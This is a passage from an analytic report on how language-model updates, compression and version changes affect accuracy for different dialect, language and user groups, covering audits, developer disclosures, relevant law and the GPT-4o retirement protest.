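The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still do better in standard American English than in African American English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave eight models about 1,200 reasoning problems written in both dialects. All eight scored higher on the standard version, by 1.5 to 5.7 points when they reasoned step by step. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on the standard version and 88.0% on the African American English version.

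Yang looked for the source of the gap at each stage of building and running a model:

- Tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model reads, used about 0.07 more pieces per word for African American English. But when Yang made nine models read the text one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four.
- To study pretraining, Yang calculated how each problem would change a model's internal numbers if the model trained on it. The changes from the two dialect versions of one problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.
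- Eight of ten reward models, which developers use in preference tuning, scored the same correct answer differently depending on the dialect of the problem. The preferred dialect varied with the subject, so reward models seem unlikely to correct the gap consistently.

Yang trained no models, so the study can't say which stage causes the gap or how much each one contributes.

These are gaps within one model, but the published scores also allow a rough comparison between a smaller model and a larger one from the same family. Subtracting one from the other gives these gains with step-by-step reasoning:

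| Change of model | Gain, standard American English (points) | Gain, African American English (points) | Gap between dialects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B → 70B | +17.8 | +19.1 | 5.7 → 4.4 |
| Gemma 12B → 27B | +2.8 | +5.4 | 4.2 → 1.6 |
| Qwen 8B → 27B | +11.2 | +8.3 | 1.5 → 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 mini → GPT-5.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 3.4 → 3.1 |

Scores rose for both dialects in every row. The gap between the dialects nearly tripled for Qwen, even though its African American English score rose by more than 8 points. The GPT gains are small enough to be due to chance in a test of 1,200 problems.

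The Gemma row also obscures a loss on logic problems. Accuracy on them fell by 10.2 points in standard English and 4.6 in African American English, while accuracy on planning problems rose by more than 20 points in both dialects. Someone who used Gemma mostly for logic would have been worse off with the larger model in either dialect.

### Compression

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters (its internal numbers) less precisely, usually lowers quality somewhat. Researchers disagree about whether speakers of some languages lose more than others. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), the first broad study of the question, covered four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters and up to 23 languages. It found that the effects differed by language and were occasionally beneficial. The worst losses were in languages with little training text and in those that don't use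 the Latin alphabet.

*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) reports much larger differences under harsher compression. Thomas stored models with fewer than 4 billion parameters at three bits per number and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

By contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss for a compressed Llama 3.3 70B on the MixEval benchmark. The two results are compatible. A model with 70 billion parameters probably has more capacity to spare than one with 3 billion, and the studies used different compression methods and measures. Finding no disproportionate loss also does not rule out an equal loss in every language.

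Developers can reduce the damage from quantization by changing the sample text that many methods use to determine which numbers need the most precision. Developers often choose English text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) tested other languages and mixtures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages, although the improvement was modest.

Thomas instead added a small correction for each language after compression. Each one increased the model's size by 0.12% and took less than 20 minutes to train. In languages with non-Latin scripts, the corrections closed 70% to 83% of the perplexity gap that compression had opened, but only 17% to 28% of the accuracy gap on a multilingual knowledge test. A developer who checked only perplexity would have thought the problem mostly solved, which is also a reason to be cautious about the dialect results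 of Held and colleagues.

Compression also makes models cheaper and faster, so some users may be better off overall. But *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* notes that poorly served languages are often spoken where computing power is scarce. The people with the most reason to use a compressed model may therefore speak the languages in which compression harms its performance most.

### New versions under the same name

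Accuracy usually rises from one version of a model to the next, but many individual answers get worse. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open-weight models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 contained negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new model got wrong. The table covers three of the benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Each cell shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

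| Update | MMLU-Pro | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +7.5; 5.2% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +23.6; 20.0% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +1.8; 55.2% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +19.6; 6.1% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +32.0; 17.7% | +15.0; 12.9% |

The Mistral update lost more than half of the old model's correct answers on MATH, even though average accuracy went up. Guessing probably inflates the loss rates on MMLU-Pro. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the old ones were right only 28% to 42% of the time. Some of those correct answers must have been guesses, and a different model will often guess differently.

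Sheng and Lu then tried to predict negative flips. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random negative flip above a random answer that didn't flip, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's lack of confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. In live use nobody knows which questions those are, and over all questions the score dropped to 0.59–0.63, because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities the two models gave to the same answer often added information. No predictor worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely helped.

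A good predictor would let a developer send risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu simulated this for three updates, sending back the riskiest 10% of requests. On one set of programming problems, rerouting repaired 29.4% of the negative flips after the Gemma update and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. In the other two cases, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The researchers chose the predictors after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

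In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied how newer models grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, a task that businesses give to models. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model version and counted how often the grade matched a human's.

Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised the match rate from 23.0% to 35.9% on one dataset and from 23.8% to 40.7% on another, but Llama 3.1 got about 29% of Llama 3's correct grades wrong. The paper reports this loss as a regression rate of 6.7%, which must be a share of all the passages. The rate for going back from 3.1 to 3 is 21.8%, and subtracting 6.7% from it gives 15.1 points, the net gain in accuracy over both datasets.

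The same correction makes another result look worse. Yu and colleagues write that GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of the correct grades given by its predecessor, GPT-4o mini. The older model was right on 56% to 60% of passages, so losing 28% of those would have lowered the match rate by at most 17 points, but it fell by 20 to 22. If 28.0% is instead a share of all passages, GPT-5 mini lost almost half of the older model's correct grades.

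That drop occurred with short instructions to give a grade directly. With a second set of instructions, which had the model first check the passage against a list of questions, the same update raised the match rate from 39.0% to 45.1% on one dataset and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the other. Two companies could therefore adopt the same update, and one would get a much worse product because of how it had written its instructions.

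Both studies counted test items and did not measure what happened to groups of users. To find out whom the negative flips affect, a researcher would need to know who asks which questions.

### The best model depends on the language

People also change models by switching to a rival that ranks higher. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an overall ranking works for speakers of different languages. Its benchmark has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly taken from local school, professional and licensing exams rather than translated from English.

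Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, at 79.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 74.5%. But another model scored higher than Gemini in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those, so in many of the others the lead may have been due to chance. A company that moved all its customers from GPT-5.5 to Gemini because of its higher average would gain about two points overall but could leave speakers of some languages with a worse model.

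The benchmark also includes successive generations of two open-weight families. Romanou and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on local knowledge, and the differences between generations are as follows:

| Type of question | Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B (points) | Qwen 3 32B → Qwen 3.5 27B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is the same everywhere, such as in mathematics | +5.7 | −0.3 |
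| Answer depends on the country, such as a speed limit | +9.3 | −0.3 |
| Widely documented fact about a place | +11.5 | +4.2 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | +10.1 | −0.1 |
| All questions | +7.4 | −0.3 |

The new Gemma improved on every type of question. The new Qwen, which is slightly smaller, improved on well-known facts and scored about the same on the rest. When the researchers asked the same questions in English, the new Qwen did 2.9 points worse than the old one overall and 3.5 points worse on facts from local sources. So an Indonesian who asks about local customs in English might lose more from this update than one who asks in Indonesian.

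The paper doesn't break these generational gains down by language, so a few of the 91 may have lost even from the Gemma update.

### A product repaired for its worst-served group

The clearest before-and-after results for groups of people come from outside language models. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three gender classifiers from the Gender Shades study on the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The retest took place in August 2018, about 15 months after the original tests.

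| Company | Error, everyone | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, darker-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 0.3% |
| IBM | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.0% → 0.6% |
| Face++ | 9.9% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.7% → 1.3% |

Errors also fell for lighter-skinned women at all three companies. For lighter-skinned men, they were already below 1% and barely changed. Errors rose noticeably only for darker-skinned men with Face++, by about two extra mistakes among some 320 men. With a margin of one percentage point, all three updates would pass on the raw scores, though a group of 320 is too small for a proper non-inferiority test.

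The worst-served group could evidently make large gains without other groups losing accuracy. Public criticism may have helped, since Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women in 2018. The updated systems may have improved less on other photographs, because the companies in the first audit knew what kind of test they had failed and could have tuned their systems to it.

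### What is still missing

None of these studies compares the old and new versions of a deployed chatbot on the same requests, separately for each user group. The face-analysis audit made a similar comparison for a much simpler product. Among the language model studies, those with recognisable groups mostly use small or unreleased models, and those of real version changes don't separate results by group.

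Outsiders could fill part of the gap with existing material. *INCLUDE-2.0* averages about 2,400 questions per language. If two successive models disagreed on 10% of them, the standard error of the gain in a typical language would be about 0.64 points. By the method used in the 20-group example, an update that changed no language's accuracy would have an 80% chance of passing in all 91 languages with a margin of about 3 points. At 20% disagreement, the margin would need to be about 4 points, and languages with fewer questions would need a wider one. These margins are too wide to rule out small losses, but the test would catch a loss as large as group B's 8 points.

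The researchers would have to run the old model, or save its answers, before the provider shuts it down. They would also be testing the models on exam questions. Only the provider can draw a random sample of what Bengali speakers, blind users or call-centre staff actually ask and run both models on it.

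## What developers publish about groups when they release a model

Outsiders can't test a model on what its users actually ask, so they depend on what the developer publishes. For most large models this includes a system card or model card. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would report on important new models and discuss fairness and bias in those reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, which critics called a breach of the company's public commitments. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, now lists a card for that model, dated June 2025.

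Someone checking whether an update harmed a group would want the group's scores under both models, the number of test questions, the uncertainty in the scores, a statement of any declines, and the rule the developer used to decide on the release. Developers now often publish the old model's results beside the new one's, but many of the results about groups are averages across several groups.

### What recent releases show

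The table covers Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its page for Gemma 4, a leading open-weight model.

| New model | Earlier model beside it | A result that bears on groups | What that result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Scores for kinds of work, such as knowledge work and robotics | Whether people in some occupations lost |
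| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | More consistent safety limits for users under 18 | Whether teenagers get better answers to permitted questions |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Multilingual safety, better by 5.45 points | Which languages improved |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Text safety, worse by 1.17 points | Whose requests the model handles less safely |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B | Multilingual accuracy, up from 67.6% to 85.2% | Whether accuracy rose in every language |

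Google is fairly open about declines. In the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, it marks improvements in green and regressions in red. It says the model's tone got slightly worse, but that this doesn't affect the model's overall safety. That may well be right, but readers can't check it against a margin set in advance.

The multilingual result is a single number for all the languages tested. If the test covered ten languages equally, safety could get 10 points worse in one of them and improve by about 7.2 points in each of the others, and the card would still show an improvement of 5.45. Google also reports only the change between the two scores. If the score is the share of answers that break Google's policies, it could have fallen from 6% to almost nothing or from 40% to about 35%.

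Google describes Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance on safety and tone as similar to the previous model's. The table of results doesn't give the size of the test, which readers need to judge whether a decline of 1.17 points counts as similar. If the two models disagreed on 10% of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 1 point with 1,000 prompts and about 0.3 points with 10,000. A decline of this size could therefore be due to chance if the test had 1,000 prompts, but it would be a clear loss if the test had 10,000.

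Text safety had improved by 1.35 points in the previous update, so the net gain over the two updates was only about 0.2 points, assuming Google used the same test both times. Google's index dates the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. When updates are this frequent, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can easily miss a slow decline.

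On Google's page, Gemma 4 scores 17.6 points higher than Gemma 3 in multilingual accuracy, a rise large enough that a loss in any major language seems unlikely. Romanou and colleagues measured a rise of only 7.4 points between the same two models. Their questions came mostly from local exams, while Google's test, MMMLU, consists of English exam questions translated into other languages. Google also ran Gemma 4 in its "thinking" mode, which Gemma 3 lacks, so that it reasoned before answering. A user who turns that mode off to save time or money may gain less than the page suggests.

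Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.2 with safeguards switched on. This is the right choice for judging an update, because users get the safeguards along with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes one model sold in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. A change to these safeguards could affect biologists a great deal while barely changing the average across all users.

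OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra achieves a "Pareto improvement" over its predecessor, meaning that it handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The term refers to these two measures, not to groups of people, so nurses who ask about overdoses could still get more refusals than before if refusals fell enough for other users. Applying safety limits more consistently to users under 18 may protect them, but it doesn't show whether the model got better at helping them with their homework.

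Cards also change after publication. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, including some figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after six days to expand on the limits of its alignment tests. The card now includes a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies when a card reports no loss for a group.

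### Tests of stereotyping

Most fairness tests in system cards don't measure how well a model serves a group. For example, the bias and integrity section in one of Anthropic's Claude system cards has three parts: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) and election integrity.

BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people in a question. A typical item describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to order a taxi on a phone, then asks who was struggling with it. The text gives no indication, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions of the question supply the missing fact, and the model should use that fact even if it contradicts the stereotype.

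This test is useful for checking whether a model makes an insulting assumption about old people, but the old people are characters in the question, not the users asking it. An update could improve a model's BBQ score while making its answers harder for older users to follow, or do the reverse.

Tests of political balance come closer to measuring how well a model serves each group. If a model writes a good speech for a supporter of one party and a poor one for a supporter of another, it serves the second person worse. But these tests compare the two sides under one model, so they wouldn't detect an update that made speeches equally worse for both.

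In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI tried to measure fairness to the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT can have access to a user's name, either from the current conversation or from its memory of an earlier one. The researchers sent the same requests under names associated with different genders and races, then had another language model compare the answers and judge whether any differences reflected harmful stereotypes. People checked a sample of these judgements and agreed with the model more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race.

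The study found no difference in overall quality between the answers given to people with different names. When a name changed an answer, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1% of the time. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, and in the oldest model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Developers could use this method to compare an old model with a new one on the same names, which is close to testing whether each group gained. But it varies only the name, while real users with different backgrounds also ask about different things and write in different ways. If an update made a model worse at understanding Nigerian English or answering questions about Nigerian tax law, adding a Nigerian name to a request written in standard American English would not reveal it.

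### How much detail developers give

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of what developers report. It covers release documents for 186 models, plus 248 sources published later, mostly by independent researchers. It scores each on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and "performance disparity", meaning differences in how well a model works for different groups. A score of 0 means no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

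Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is real but partly reflects how the researchers collected the sources. They found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so those studies almost always contained one. They counted developers' release documents whether or not these covered the topic.

The figure of 0.77 may also be too high for release documents. Averaging the paper's quarterly scores over all 186 models gives 0.56, which matches its separate average for industry. The higher figure probably includes reports that developers published after release, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

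Scores for performance disparity varied widely between developers. These are averages over each developer's models in the sample:

| Developer | Performance disparity | Bias and harm |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Cohere | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Mistral | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Google | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| Meta | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 1.00 |
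| Ai2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Z.ai | 0.00 | 0.29 |

BigScience and Cohere probably come first because they built models for many languages, which gave them a reason to publish scores for each. The two columns often differ. Meta gave twice as much detail on bias as on performance disparity, while Mistral did the opposite, so a developer's reputation for reporting on fairness is a poor guide to whether it reports how well its model serves each group.

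Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Reporting on performance disparity, meaning how well models serve different groups, did not show the same decline. Its average score, weighted by the number of models in each quarter, was 0.61 in 2023, 0.74 in 2024 and 0.68 in the first three quarters of 2025. Over the same period, the average for bias fell from 0.87 to 0.58 and then stayed there. Reporting on performance disparity was still poor throughout, and a typical release contained less than a vague mention of it.

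The researchers interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025 to find out why. One said that evaluations tend to run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said that businesses worry about offensive output because it can embarrass them, whereas bias and unequal performance pose less risk to their reputation. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of good tests.

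If these accounts are typical, developers neglect group results because few customers ask for them, and a large customer might change that by making them a condition of purchase. But the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because they covered only ten people, few of them from outside Europe and North America.

The survey's data end in October 2025, before any of the releases in the table above. The survey measured how much developers disclosed, not whether their tests were sound. Its definition of performance disparity covers differences between groups under one model, so a developer could score 3 without publishing any group's gain from an update.

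Release documents have meanwhile expanded their coverage of subjects other than user subgroups. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends ten pages on whether people could misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons before it turns to cybersecurity. This shows that a developer can document a model in great detail once it decides that a subject matters.

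### What release notes leave out

Businesses that build on a provider's models also rely on release notes, which tend to be much shorter than system cards. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2022 update to Microsoft's image recognition service, for which the release note mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements". OpenAI illustrated the difference between two versions of GPT-3 with two sample answers.

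The researchers compared the versions before and after six updates, three to image-labelling services from Microsoft, Google and EveryPixel, and three to language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. They used a slice discovery method to find slices, or kinds of input, on which the two versions differed, then labelled examples to check that each slice matched its description. Five of the six services improved on average, and EveryPixel got slightly worse. The researchers found significant changes on more than 100 slices, and performance fell on 63 of them.

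Google's service improved overall but became 17.7 points less accurate at recognising people in black and white photographs. The update would have made it worse for a newspaper searching an archive of such photographs. OpenAI's average score for answering questions rose by 3.8 points, but while its answers to 21% of the questions improved, its answers to 14% got worse.

Different providers' updates got worse on different slices. Geography was the slice where OpenAI's update improved most and Cohere's declined most, although it had only 52 questions. A customer therefore can't learn much about one provider's update from another's.

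Eyuboglu and colleagues propose that providers publish a "ChangeList" with each update, a searchable report of the slices of data on which the model got better or worse. Customers could add slices that matter to them. In interviews, engineers and product managers said they wanted more transparent evaluations of updates. A ChangeList describes inputs rather than people, so it wouldn't show directly who was worse off, but a newspaper editor could look up "historic photographs" and decide whether the update left them worse off.

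Software for such comparisons is already available. Microsoft's Responsible AI Tracker, which compares versions of a model by cohort (its term for a group of test cases), is free and runs inside JupyterLab, which many data scientists already use. Someone still has to define the cohorts and collect enough cases for each, which accounts for most of the expense.

### Why a one-time audit expires

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps with their own audits, but an audit describes a model on a particular date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit's results stay accurate. The audit had language models play a venture capital investor. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied.

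Facchini's audit tested whether a result measured once would still hold a year later. Facchini ran it in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers. In all 16 runs on the main pitch, founders from elite universities such as Harvard received more money than founders from less famous ones. Facchini doesn't claim that this is unfair.

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service in September 2026. Two others had been retired, and the platform that served the fourth had withdrawn it. Facchini gave GPT-4.1 the same prompts as before and found that its pattern of preferences had changed (p = 0.005 for all nine effects together).

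| Effect on the amount invested by GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than another | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university rather than American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The effects are in standard deviations of the amount invested. For the elite university and the French names, the effects changed much more over the year than over the following five weeks, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation. But once the analysis allowed for the small number of names used, none of the nine changes was individually significant after Holm's correction. The evidence supports a change in the overall pattern rather than in the treatment of any particular group.

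Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it ran, because the 2025 responses don't record which model produced them. Either change can leave an auditor with an outdated result.

The results also show why an audit of gaps can mislead. The advantage of an elite university shrank from €16,950 to €12,966, but the average investment also fell by 4.7%. Half the founders in the test had been to elite universities, so the narrower gap by itself would have raised the amount for the others by about €2,000. If the average investment started above roughly €42,000, as seems likely for a start-up, the fall in the average outweighed that gain, and both groups received less than before.

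The model's user was the investment fund, not these founders, and the fund might have been happy with the change. A developer that measures gains only for its customers would miss people like the founders, who didn't choose the product but are affected by its decisions.

### Successors with the same bias in a different form

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its provider's newer one. All four newer models still favoured founders from elite universities, but the overall pattern of effects differed significantly in every pair. The pattern changed most between DeepSeek's models. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. With the new model, these differences were 33 points and €9,403.

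Averaged over all founders, including those who received nothing, DeepSeek's elite advantage more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds. In three of the four pairs, including DeepSeek's, the models were tested a year apart, so some of the difference could have arisen before the successor was released. OpenAI's pair was the only one tested on the same day, and its change in elite advantage wasn't significant after correction.

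Test results may not hold even over shorter intervals. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model name was the same in every response. Facchini repeated the run only once and can't rule out that the rise reflects large day-to-day variation in this model's results.

Providers decide when to change or shut down a model, and doing so puts earlier audits of it out of date. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. For generally available models, stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no provider promised by contract that a model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, customers received three months' notice instead of the six the provider had stated. One case was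 GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut the model down in January 2027.

A developer may also keep accepting a model's name after it stops serving that model. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but a business that didn't read it might not have known it was no longer using the model it had audited.

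Facchini suggests auditing a whole class of models rather than one, since the preference for elite universities persisted across all of them. Facchini also suggests requiring providers to give notice, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model in every response, so that customers know when to repeat the audit.

Only the second would help much with testing an update for harm. Auditing a class of models can show that they tend to favour certain people, but whether an update passes depends on the size of a change, and that size varied. A customer who wants to compare the two models also has to save the old model's answers before its behaviour changes.

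The study is also limited to one task with invented founders, and nobody checked how people would perceive the founders' names. Facchini developed the theory behind the study after seeing the first two rounds of data. The general conclusion doesn't depend heavily on these details, because an audit of a retired model can't describe its replacement.

### What the law requires of an update

No rule discussed here requires a developer to show that an update leaves no group worse off. Some laws require results by group, and others require a new check when a product changes, but laws seldom combine the two requirements.

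Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by that of the most-selected group. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum impact ratio.

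An impact ratio compares groups' selection rates under one version of a tool. Suppose the old version selected 40% of men and 32% of women, and the new one selects 30% of men and 27% of women. The impact ratio for women rises from 0.80 to 0.90, although women are now less likely to get an interview. The law also schedules audits by date, so if the provider replaces the underlying model a month after the audit, the published result can remain in use for another eleven months.

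The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about performance in high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 13 requires a high-risk system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for those groups as well as overall. The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy for each group or require a comparison with the previous version.

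A developer must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. An update that lowered accuracy for one group might not qualify if the system still met the Act's general requirements. Article 72 also requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life. As Facchini points out, a company that builds its system on someone else's model has this duty even though it doesn't control the model, and the Act doesn't appear to set a notice period for changes to the model.

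An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because many people use it, so most of the updates described in this report would fall outside these duties even after those dates.

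American medical device regulation comes closest to a release rule for model updates. A manufacturer normally needs new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

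FDA guidance completed in December 2024 explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The manufacturer should describe the planned changes, set out how it will test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The test data should represent the patients the device is for, including by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The plan should compare the changed device with the existing one and consider the combined effect of several changes, which would help catch small losses that add up. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

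The guidance is nonbinding and doesn't require every patient group to do at least as well as before. But the manufacturer has to define success before seeing the results, so a plan could easily include a non-inferiority test for each group, with margins that the manufacturer and the FDA agree on in advance.

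## Should an update have to leave no group worse off?

No law described above forces a developer to leave every group at least as well off, so companies can decide whether to hold themselves to that standard. The argument that they should has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users did not choose the change.
2. A gain to some users does not compensate the others who lose.
3. The developer could have kept the old model for those who lose.
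4. So a developer who imposes the loss has to justify it.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 is a useful case for testing this argument, because thousands of users explained publicly what they had lost.

### What GPT-4o's users lost

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest that followed. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% described being emotionally attached to it, and 6% described both. One person had relied on it as a partner in a creative business. Others had given it a name and were grieving for it.

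Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% complained that nothing equivalent had replaced it. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has not finished checking the results against human coding.

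Neither study shows how many users were worse off, because people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. But the complaints show that testing accuracy alone isn't enough, because GPT-5 could have answered more of these people's questions correctly and still been less pleasant to talk to.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That may be true of many posts. Users who grieve are still worse off, although their grief may fade in a way that a loss of accuracy would not.

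### How far the premises hold

GPT-4o's users did not choose its removal, and many particularly resented having no choice. In Lai's sample, 52% of the posts with words such as "forced" (16 of 31) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about lost choice.

A developer could answer that people who sign up for ChatGPT know that it changes. They may also benefit from a policy that allows some losses. Suppose each of ten updates raises nine groups by 2 points and lowers a tenth by 1. If a different group loses each time, every group ends up 17 points ahead, so anyone would have good reason to accept the policy in advance. But a group that loses every time ends up 10 points behind. The lack of choice therefore matters most when the same people keep losing, or when one loss is too serious for them to wait for later gains.

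Gains to some users also don't compensate the others. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, but group A can't give its better answers to group B. The developer could offer B a refund or a lower price, but few of GPT-4o's defenders asked for that. Wu found a specific demand in 27,560 posts. The demand was for access to the model in 42% of them and for compensation or some other redress in only 1%.

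An uncompensated loss can still be justified. If an update helped one group avoid dangerous combinations of medicines and gave another group slightly duller recipes, most people would want the developer to release it.

OpenAI could evidently have kept GPT-4o available longer, since it brought the model back within days. Almost any developer can keep an old model available for a few months, but keeping every old model forever would be very expensive, and some are unsafe.

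The argument therefore supports a presumption against imposing losses, which a good enough reason can override. It doesn't support an absolute ban.

### Objections to the requirement

The requirement protects whatever advantages the old model happened to give, and an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows how arbitrary this can be. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) adds numbers to the example, in which a family has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. In the city, where the second child could get special treatment, the healthy child's level of well-being would be 20 and the second child's would be 10. In the suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, the levels would be 25 and 9. A rule against making either child worse off would keep the family wherever it already lived, although the children's needs are identical in both cases.

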